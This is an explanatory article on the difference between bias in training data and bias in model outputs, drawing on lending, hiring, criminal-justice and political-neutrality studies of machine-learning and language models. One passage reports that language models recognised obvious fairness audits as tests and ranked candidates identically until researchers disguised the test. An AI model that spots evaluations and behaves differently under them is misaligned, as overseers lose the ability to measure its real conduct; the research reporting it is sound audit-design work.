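# Bias in training data and bias in model outputs: how they differ and why it matters for training methods and regulation

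## Where bias can enter, from the data to the decision

In machine learning, programmers give a computer examples, such as thousands of past loans, and it works out a formula that fits them. The formula then replaces a hand-written rule for which loan applications to approve. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such systems to make or guide decisions about people. Since the mid-2010s, journalists and researchers have shown that some of these systems treat people differently by race or sex, and the usual explanation is "biased data".

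Dataset bias is a systematic gap between the examples a system learned from and the facts about its target population, the people on whom an organisation will use it. Output bias is an unjustified systematic difference in how the system's predictions, decisions or text treat groups of people. Either can occur without the other, so fixing one may not fix the other.

### From applicants to loans

When a bank lends to households, its target population is the people who apply. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that lenders aim their offers at only some people, so a fairness check that covers only applicants can miss unfairness in how people came to apply.

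The bank's training data has one row for each past borrower. Each row contains facts about the borrower, called features (income, debts, years in the present job and earlier loans), and the outcome, called the label ("repaid" or "defaulted"). Somebody at the bank chose each column and how to fill it in. The bank can't measure reliability directly, for example, so it uses a credit score, hoping that the score is a close approximation.

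Training is a search. The computer starts with a formula full of adjustable numbers, predicts an answer for each past borrower, compares the predictions with the labels and adds up the errors. Then it nudges the numbers so that the total shrinks, and repeats this until the total stops falling. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the goal in one line: find the function f that minimises

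E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P̂ [ J( f(x), y ) ]

Here x stands for a person's features, y for the label, J for the penalty for a wrong prediction (in the simplest case, 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit), and P̂ for the mix of examples in the training data. The goal is to make the average penalty over the bank's own records as small as possible. But y is the recorded outcome, which may differ from what happened, and the people in the records may not resemble next year's applicants. If clerks recorded half the defaults wrongly, the search would still minimize the average penalty against those incorrect records.

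The finished model takes a new applicant's features and returns a prediction, say an 8% chance of default. The bank then decides what to do with that number, so the same prediction can lead to quite different treatment. Gillis's *The Input Fallacy* describes a lender that turns the predicted chance of default into an interest rate. Another bank might refuse everyone above 10%, or let a loan officer overrule the model.

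Suresh and Guttag describe the path from data to decision as a chain of functions. Sampling picks some people out of the population. Measurement turns their true qualities and outcomes into recorded features and labels. Training produces a model, and a final function combines the model's prediction with whatever else the decision-maker knows to produce a decision. Dataset bias comes from sampling and measurement. Output bias can start at any step, but it appears only at the end. Decisions also affect later data, since the loans a bank makes this year become its training data later.

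### Two meanings of one word

To a statistician, bias is systematic error against a true value. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, while one that varies by up to two kilos either way is noisy. Mitchell and colleagues note that, strictly, the word applies to estimators (procedures for calculating an estimate), not to data. In the moral and legal sense, bias is unjustified unequal treatment, which statistical bias need not involve.

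Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, takes the distinction between bias in the technical, value-neutral sense and bias "of moral import" from Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper on computer systems. The paper equates the second kind with unfair discrimination, which means denying someone a good or assigning them a bad outcome "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". A model that overstates every applicant's risk of default by three points is biased in the technical sense, but it may not give anyone grounds to complain of discrimination.

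Much of the public argument about biased AI comes from people switching between these senses. In June 2020, a picture spread on Twitter showing that a program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the program had learned from a collection of mostly white faces, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. LeCun then argued bitterly with Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team at the time.

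LeCun's diagnosis is plausible for that one program, but it fails as a general rule. Stinson's counterexample is alphabetical order. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people, so the initial of a surname is a proxy for race, meaning that it carries information about race without naming it. In the 2020–21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area sorted online pupils into virtual classes by surname and then ran short of teachers. Pupils at the end of the alphabet, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Every surname on the list was correct, so there were no errors in the data to fix.

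Stinson compares this with a university mathematics exam in which the last alphabetical group, about 80 students, sat in a separate hall. All but one of the students whose names began with Z were Asian. But the hall had the same lighting, paper and desks as the others, so nobody was disadvantaged. The two cases differ in what the sorting decided. Alphabetical order contains no arithmetical error, but the parents in Toronto were not complaining about one, so the argument that algorithms are just mathematics and therefore cannot be biased does not answer them.

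Scholarly usage adds to the confusion. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) lists human, machine, systemic, societal, historical, sampling and observation bias, among others, and finds considerable overlap and confusion among them. In *Systemic Data Bias in Real-World AI Systems*, Falelakis, Dimara and Anagnostopoulos (2026) apply "data bias" to a structural feature of systems that runs from data collection through to deployment, so the term covers some failures even when no dataset is at fault. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects instead that defining bias as a departure from the truth is too narrow, because it leaves out both the harm and the social conditions behind it. That is a fair criticism of anyone who equates fairness with accuracy. It is also a reason to keep separate terms for bad records and bad treatment, since with a single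 word for both we could not say that one may occur without the other.

### What makes a dataset biased

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the training data and the facts about the target population that the data should record. Scattered typing errors that affect everyone equally are not dataset bias. Nobody can tell whether a dataset is biased by examining it alone, because the answer also depends on the target population and the data's purpose.

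On the population, Suresh and Guttag give the example of data that represents Boston well and Indianapolis badly. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) turns the idea into a number with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions lies from another:

D = Σ P_data(a) × log [ P_data(a) / P_target(a) ]

The sum runs over the groups a, and D is zero when the dataset has the same proportions as the target population. Say that 90% of the bank's past borrowers belong to group A and 10% to group B, while its applicants divide 80 to 20. With natural logarithms, D comes to about 0.037. Now the bank opens branches in a city where half the applicants belong to group B. D rises to about 0.37, ten times as much, although not one row of the data has changed. (The measure compares group shares and nothing else. A file full of false labels could score a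 perfect zero.)

Whether a dataset is biased depends just as much on its purpose. The bank's file of past loans may be a complete and correct record of the money it lent, which is all an auditor needs. But the file is badly incomplete as a guide to which applicants would repay, because it leaves out everyone the bank turned away. In database management, *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) classes bias as an "error indicator" rather than an error, because only someone who knows the intended task can judge whether an imbalance is a fault.

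*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) distinguishes dataset bias from the failings of models: even a model that made no errors on its training data would reflect the bias in that data. It would also pass a test on fresh data drawn in the same way. Developers usually test a finished model on records they held back from training. A bank that does this will get good results despite the bias, because the held-back records share it.

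### Four kinds of gap

The simplest kind is under-representation, where some people or cases appear less often than they should. If the bank gathers its records through a smartphone app, older and poorer customers will be scarce in them, since fewer of them own smartphones. According to Suresh and Guttag, ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures used to train many image-recognition systems, drew about 45% of its images from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model will probably also be less reliable for a group that makes up only 5% of the real population, because even a perfect sample contains few of its members. Suresh and Guttag call this "representation bias" too, but by the definition above the dataset is not biased, because it matches the population.

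Label bias occurs when the recorded answers are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. For example, the bank's collections staff might telephone some customers who miss a payment, sort the matter out and record the loan as repaid, but record other customers who are just as late as defaulters. If the customers who get the calls mostly belong to one group, the labels exaggerate the difference between the groups. In a well-known example from criminal justice, developers who want to predict reoffending use arrest records. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers a group whose members are more likely to be arrested for the same crime, which makes their recorded reoffending too high compared with that of other groups. In medicine, a label may be a stand-in from the start. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health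 datasets* gives the example of a developer who estimates how much care patients need from how much their care cost.

Adding more data from the same source does not fix label bias. Suresh and Guttag give the example of two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses smiles on women's faces, and it improves when she adds pictures of women until the sexes are equal in number. Her colleague has a system that learned from human ratings of job candidates and seldom predicts that a woman is suitable. He also adds many more women, with ratings from the same source, but nothing changes. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes label bias as fundamentally unobservable from observational data alone, because a gap between two groups in the records looks the same whether the labels are biased or the groups really differ. Distinguishing between these explanations requires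 experts, a second measure of the outcome or an experiment.

Features can also contain errors, and these can affect one group more than another. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) analyses errors in features separately from errors in labels, because the same fairness rule can be robust to one but fail under the other. Mitchell and colleagues mention immigrant communities that, at least historically, did more of their borrowing informally. A bank's records don't include those loans, so they understate the reliability of a borrower who repaid every one. Gillis makes a similar point about credit scores, which have traditionally counted mortgage payments but not rent paid on time. Some people have no score at all. Gillis cites US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau figures in which about 15% of Black and Latino consumers are "credit invisible", compared with 9% of white consumers.

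The largest study of this problem in lending is *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), which linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to property and demographic records. Blattner and Nelson checked how well a widely used credit score, at the time of a mortgage application, predicted later default. On a standard measure of how well a score ranks defaulters as riskier than repayers, it did 7% to 9% worse for minority or low-income applicants. To test whether this gap came from the scoring formula or the credit reports, they trained separate models for each group and, in another test, gave the groups different weight in training. Neither change did much to close the gap. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans or a short history, explained roughly half of it.

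Blattner and Nelson call this "data bias" but concede in a footnote that it need not be bias in the statistical sense. The score can be right on average for both groups but less precise for one. This still fits the definition of dataset bias, though less clearly than the other examples do. The individual errors may be random, but the lower precision consistently affects the same group.

The last kind is specific to decisions. The bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, so earlier decisions determine which cases have labels, which are called selective labels. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe this problem for bail, where a court can see whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge has released that defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) notes that the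 evidence for judging a new system comes from the system that people hope to improve.

Under-representation means that the data include too few people from some group. With selective labels, the bank may have detailed application data on the people it refused but not know whether they would have repaid. Suppose that its past loan officers approved members of group A who earned over $30,000 and members of group B who earned over $50,000. The bank then has no outcome for any member of group B who earned $40,000, and more records from the same years will not supply one. Mitchell and colleagues describe two ways to handle the missing outcomes. A modeller can extend the pattern from approved borrowers to everyone else, or assume that everyone the bank refused would have defaulted. They think the second assumption is convenient but unlikely to hold. Credit analysts also use "reject inference",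 which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as estimating the missing outcomes.

Lenders routinely build and test their scoring models on applicants they previously accepted, as Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues observe in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing a lending model only on approved applicants gave systematically wrong estimates of its accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

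### An accurate record of an unequal world

All four kinds involve an inaccurate record. It is harder to say whether an accurate record can be biased. For example, a woman earns $45,000 in a job for which her employer, who discriminates, pays an equally skilled man $52,000. When she applies for a loan, the bank correctly records her income as $45,000.

Mitchell and colleagues likewise ask whether crime data would be free of bias if crime could be measured perfectly. They answer that it would be in a statistical sense but not in a normative one, because crime rates reflect an unjust society, including how that society defines crime. They divide "biased data" into statistical bias, a mismatch between the sample and the world as it is, and societal bias, an objectionable social structure that the data accurately records. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) illustrates both with redlining,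 the practice of refusing mortgages in neighbourhoods where minorities live. Redlining's effect on where people live is a societal bias, while a database that records their housing incorrectly has a statistical bias.

For lenders, Gillis distinguishes between inputs from a "biased world" and inputs with "biased measurement". The woman's salary is a biased-world input because the injustice happened at her workplace and the bank just recorded the result. If the bank had ignored her earnings from a second job because they came without a payslip, that would be biased measurement. Gillis warns that the two are often impossible to tell apart in practice. A bank can discover that recorded income varies with race and still not know how much of the variation comes from unequal pay and how much from its own rules about what counts as income, such as whether to include gifts from relatives.

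People disagree about whether bias in the world counts as bias in the data. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces this kind of disagreement to assumptions that nobody can check. The paper distinguishes the qualities on which a decision-maker would like to decide (the "construct space") from the recorded features (the "observed space") and from the decisions themselves. For example, a college would like to admit students on ability and perseverance, but has to use grades and test scores. Nobody sees the construct space directly, so everyone has to assume something about it. On the view the paper calls "what you see is what you get", the recorded features closely track the real qualities, so a recorded gap between groups is a real gap. On the view it calls "we're all equal", the groups hardly differ in the real qualities, so the recorded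 gap must come from somewhere else.

Friedler and colleagues allow another reading of "we're all equal", in which groups do differ at present but a fair decision-maker should act as though they did not, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. They treat the two readings as one because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that this hides the point in dispute. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they distinguish the potential a person is born with from the abilities that person has realised by the time of the decision. Schools, family money and stereotypes act between birth and the decision, and they call the effect of these "life's bias". Measurement bias comes afterwards, between realised abilities and the record of them. Hertweck and colleagues do not assume that life's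 bias is always unjust, since groups can come to differ in ability without anyone having wronged them.

Whether the $45,000 salary is biased data depends on what people use it to measure. If the bank wants to know whether the applicant can meet the repayments, the figure is accurate and relevant, because she really does have $7,000 a year less to pay with, and the dataset is not biased. If somebody reads the same figure as a sign of her skill or diligence, it understates her, and the column has become a biased measurement. The difference matters in practice. Blattner and Nelson note that landlords, insurers and employers use credit scores too, and an employer who buys one is unlikely to be using it to predict mortgage repayments. Part of the disagreement therefore goes away once people say what the data should record.

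Whether to call accurate data "biased" is a choice of terminology, with arguments on each side. Suresh and Guttag count "historical bias" among their sources of harm and define it as present even with perfect sampling and measurement. Their example is an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women held 5% of the top posts at Fortune 500 companies. Results that showed 5% women would be accurate but might still do harm, and Google changed its results to show more women. Confining "dataset bias" to gaps between record and fact risks implying that "unbiased data" is harmless. *Conservative AI and social inequality* warns that an algorithm can reinforce an injustice by reproducing it accurately.

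The wider usage costs more, however. If an accurate record counts as biased whenever the world behind it is unjust, nearly every dataset about people is biased, and the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do. A lender can repair biased measurement by measuring better. Fannie Mae, the American mortgage-finance company, announced in September 2021 that it would start to consider rent paid on time. No improvement in record-keeping will raise a salary that discrimination has held down. If it is wrong to charge the woman more for her loan, the wrong lies in the decision, and that is where someone has to correct it. (Whether the law asks lenders to do so is unsettled, as Gillis notes.)

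On the narrower usage, data and outputs can combine in four ways.

| | Outputs biased | Outputs not biased |
|---|---|---|
| **Data biased** | Falelakis and colleagues describe health-care systems that took the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need and underestimated the needs of marginalised patients. | A bank's records contain too few rural borrowers, but income and debts predict default equally well in town and country, and its model serves both alike. |
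| **Data not biased** | School boards near Toronto sorted pupils by their correct surnames when teachers were scarce, and Stinson reports that mostly Chinese-Canadian children waited two extra weeks for lessons. | A university sorted students into exam halls by their correct surnames, and in Stinson's account every hall was equally good. |

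## Output bias and how it is measured

The Toronto school boards and the university both sorted people by surname, and only the consequences differed. An auditor looking for output bias therefore has to examine what happens to people. A single case is not enough, so the auditor has to compare rates across groups, such as how often each group gets an interview or how often the system is wrong about each. People then have to decide whether any difference is justified.

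### One shortlist, four comparisons

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose which applicants to interview. A thousand people apply from each of two groups, A and B. Suppose also that an auditor knows which applicants could do the job well. Half of group A and a quarter of group B could do so, and these shares are the groups' base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 200 |
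| Qualified but rejected | 100 | 50 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 100 | 50 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 400 | 700 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The model shortlists 500 people from group A and 250 from group B, so the selection rates are 50% and 25%. Dividing group B's rate by group A's gives an impact ratio of 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the US government's 1978 guidelines on hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. It does not by itself make an employer liable. To reach 0.8, the model would have to shortlist 400 people from group B, but at most 250 of them could do the job.

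Regulators often use the same arithmetic in lending, where they call it the adverse impact ratio. Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, object that a low approval rate may simply reflect a difference in creditworthiness. An auditor with the same concern can look only at qualified applicants. The model shortlists 400 of the 500 qualified applicants in group A and 200 of the 250 in group B, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 80% for both.

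The model shortlists 100 of the 500 unqualified applicants in group A but only 50 of the 750 in group B, which gives false positive rates (FPR) of 20% and 6.7%. An unqualified member of group A is therefore three times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified member of group B. The manager who conducts the interviews would not see this difference. That manager cares about the share of shortlisted people who can do the job, called the positive predictive value (PPV), which is 80% in both groups.

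Researchers turn each comparison into a fairness condition. In these conditions, Ŷ = 1 means a favourable output, Y = 1 means the person is truly qualified, and G is the person's group. The share of group A that receives a favourable output is P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A).

Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds: equal opportunity, and also P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

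Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The shortlist satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails demographic parity and equalized odds. Whether it is biased depends on which condition the employer ought to meet, and that may vary with the setting. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. In any setting, demographic parity has the practical advantage that an auditor can check it without knowing who was truly qualified.

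### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute about output bias was over how to measure it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. It found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Such a score is a false positive, and it harms the defendant. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk scores were equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-scoring people in each group went on to reoffend.

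Chouldechova showed that both sides had their figures right, and that equal reliability made unequal error rates unavoidable. The proof uses only the definitions. In a group of N people with base rate p, the number of true positives is TPR × p × N, and the number of false positives is FPR × (1 − p) × N. Since PPV is the share of positive outputs that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones for every correct one. Therefore

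FPR × (1 − p) × N = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR × p × N

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × N gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In the shortlist, PPV and TPR are 0.8 for both groups. The identity gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A, whose base rate is 50%, and 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.067 for group B, whose base rate is 25%. With these base rates, no model could keep PPV and TPR at 0.8 in both groups and also make the false positive rates equal.

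To equalize the shortlisting rates by lowering group A's to 6.7%, with PPV still at 80%, the model would have to shortlist only 27% of group A's qualified applicants. Raising group B's rate to 20% at the same PPV is impossible because it would take a true positive rate of 240%. The employer could instead let PPV differ and have the model shortlist 150 unqualified people from group B rather than 50. This would satisfy equalized odds, but only 57% of group B's shortlist could do the job, compared with 80% of group A's. The impact ratio would rise to 0.7, still below the four-fifths threshold.

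Chouldechova examines the same choices for COMPAS, using ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. In these records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV were kept equal across the two groups and the false positive rate for Black defendants were lowered to match that for white defendants, COMPAS would fail to flag about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that letting PPV differ is better, at least in some cases, and finds that even a small difference greatly widens the range of possible error rates.

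The identity implies only that an imperfect model cannot have equal PPV, TPR and FPR across groups when base rates differ. Any two of these can still be equal, as in the shortlist, and all three can be nearly equal if the base rates are close. A perfect predictor can have all three equal because it has no false positives in either group. The identity does not determine which equality matters most.

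It also does not show that the gap in COMPAS was harmless. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which a high-risk score brings a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score adds 12 months and the gap is 20 percentage points, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate serve 2.4 months more on average. Criminal history does not fully explain the gap. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that a Black defendant who did not reoffend still had 1.72 times the odds of a high-risk score.

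### Tests that change only the name

All of these measures except demographic parity require someone to know the truth about each applicant. Long before language models existed, economists who study discrimination developed a method that doesn't require this. They send employers pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's group, usually the name, so a consistent difference in the replies must come from that sign. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to large American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

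Researchers now run the same experiment on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings. They made up four pairs of candidates for each posting, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

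The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white names, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and the other four showed no gap distinguishable from zero. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, though the older generation in their study consists of a single model.

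These gaps also show that the impact ratio measures something very different from statistical significance. GPT-3.5-turbo returned "yes" for about 91% of candidates, so its gap of 2.12 points corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.98. It easily passes the four-fifths rule, even though the gap is far too consistent to be chance. Claude 3 Haiku, the model with the 5.8-point gap, returned "yes" for only about a quarter of candidates. Its rates were roughly 22% for men and 28% for women, a ratio of 0.79, which is just below the threshold. The same gap would have passed in a model with a higher overall rate of "yes" answers.

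A model can also give different answers to the two names in many pairs while its average gap stays near zero. GPT-5.4-mini, released in 2026, showed no significant racial gap, yet it gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7% of the total. The white name got the interview in 871 of these pairs and the Black name in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. GPT-3.5-turbo, which showed a clear bias, gave different answers in only 6% of pairs. Some of these differences may be random variation, some of which remains even when researchers set a model to give its most likely answer. The GPT-5.4-mini result is not output bias as defined here, because neither group loses systematically, but individual candidates could still miss an interview because of their names.

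Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar pattern when four models wrote nearly a million summaries of résumés for someone else to judge. Changing the candidate's name barely affected the facts in a summary but did affect the evaluative wording, mostly in extreme cases. When a model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions were unstable in both directions. Nghiem and colleagues warn that a conventional audit might miss this instability.

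The bias an audit finds can also depend on the task it sets. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made 12 versions of each, for men and women in six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment for each version. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, one of the five, put the male versions $899 higher when it played an ordinary recruiter, but it had favoured women for interviews by 1.85 points in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

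Part of the explanation may be that Keita and colleagues changed the descriptions as well as the names. Their male versions contained words such as "technical" and their female versions words such as "understanding", since people often describe men and women in these ways. To separate the effects, they used the same description in both versions of 300 résumés and varied only the name, title and pronouns. Three of the four models in this check still estimated more for men when given the role of an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when given the role of a senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

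Audits with more realistic prompts have produced larger gaps. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to a hiring prompt produced differences of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these differences.

The most careful test of newer models found no reliable difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions about them or ranked them four at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups in advance. Chance alone would make about two of these "significant" at the usual 5% level, so they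 corrected for the number of comparisons, and none was significant after the correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 points.

The value of a null result depends on how well the test can detect a real effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their analysis by adding artificial gaps of known size to the medical rankings. It estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller gap included zero, so the test could easily have missed an effect that small. In hiring, where they collected extra data, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than about a twentieth of a place. Their limits for lending and medicine were several times looser.

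Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can identify an obvious audit. When one résumé appeared under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence about the effect of race. The researchers therefore disguised the test by mixing strong and weak résumés and placing each group equally often in each position. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. In these disguised tests, being listed first in the request raised a candidate's ranking by about a tenth of a place. This effect was at least comparable to any effect of race or sex, and an auditor who always listed one group first would have mistaken it for bias.

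Name-swapping measures only the response to the name, and better design can't make it cover everything else that goes with group membership. A model that never sees names will pass automatically, even if it marks down everyone with a career break and most of those people are women. Names suggest class and education as well as race, so even a clear gap leaves some doubt about what the model responded to.

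### Political even-handedness

When a system produces text instead of a decision, there is no selection rate to compare, so developers measure political bias by comparing how well the system treats people with opposing opinions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy and the other for an essay in favour of a Republican one. A second model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge the other side.

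Anthropic tested models for political bias and scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as even-handed in 97% of cases, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, its own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, which could have biased the scores. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample, the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But agreement between graders doesn't prove that either is right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases in which GPT-5 passed a pair even though one answer, polite and neutral in tone, had not done what the user asked.

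OpenAI took a different approach in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, from a loaded liberal version through a neutral one to a loaded conservative one. A grader model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as its own
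- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, meaning their answers were less biased. Loaded liberal questions biased the answers more than loaded conservative questions did. From a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any political bias, partly because few people ask political questions.

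An outside test by The Washington Post produced much less favorable results. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes how the newspaper asked several models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of its answers and only the left-leaning side in 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products.

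The 30-word limit probably contributed to the disagreement, since it leaves little room for a second side, though Gemini managed to present both sides under the same limit. A bigger reason is that the tests compare different things. Anthropic asks Claude to argue each side in turn and checks that it helps both equally, whereas The Washington Post asked one question and checked which side the answer took. A model that wrote equally good essays for and against the death penalty, but opposed it whenever someone asked what should be done, would do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's.

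Two more recent studies look beyond the United States. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) compared about 148,000 texts by six models, on 107 issues, with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties and found no clear preference for any party. Most of the models were near the middle, while Grok departed from it on migration, crime and gender. *Clash of Languages* (2026) adapted Anthropic's grading instructions to measure whether a model refuses or hedges more on one side of an issue than on the other, and concluded that neutrality changes with the language of the prompt. A high score in English may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's neutrality in another language.

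Anthropic's latest figures are higher still. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, the company reported a score of 99% for three Claude 5.5 models in October 2026. The site could not find how many prompt pairs were used, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. Its own test had only 36 pairs, too few to check the claim, because a score of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate as low as 82%.

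A perfect score would not settle what neutrality means. Some scholars quoted by Schaul argue that the middle ground is itself a political position. Like demographic parity, even-handedness rewards equal treatment, whether or not the two sides have equally good evidence. Users may want that on questions of value, but where one side has its facts wrong, a model that argues both cases equally well is somewhat less accurate.

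### Profit as a test of lending

Coots and colleagues looked at how real loans turned out instead of using invented applicants. Their idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker. A lender that judges risk correctly will charge each borrower enough to cover it, so loans to different groups should earn about the same return. If one group's loans are more profitable, the lender has charged that group too much for its risk, and if they are less profitable, it has charged too little.

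Default rates can differ between groups even when the lender has done nothing wrong. Suppose a bank judges every borrower's risk of default correctly and approves everyone below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk near 2% and most in another have a risk near 8%, their default rates will differ about fourfold, even though the bank applied the same rule to both. Comparing profits avoids most of this problem because the interest rate already takes the risk into account.

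The data covered 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 through a large American online platform, which approved and priced loans automatically. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to men returned 8.3%, and loans to women returned 9.1%. By this measure, the platform favoured Black borrowers and men, and charged women too much.

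Coots and colleagues then considered explanations other than bias. A willingness to accept lower returns from safer customers would not explain the pattern, because the platform's profit targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent them. The pattern also appeared in a simulation in which everyone took the first offer, which suggests that it did not arise because some groups were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers.

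The most likely cause was miscalibrated risk estimates. A risk score is calibrated if people with the same score default equally often, regardless of group. The platform would not release its own scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same features, leaving out race and sex. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. These errors ran in a consistent direction for each group, whereas Blattner and Nelson found that scores in mortgage lending were less precise for minority applicants.

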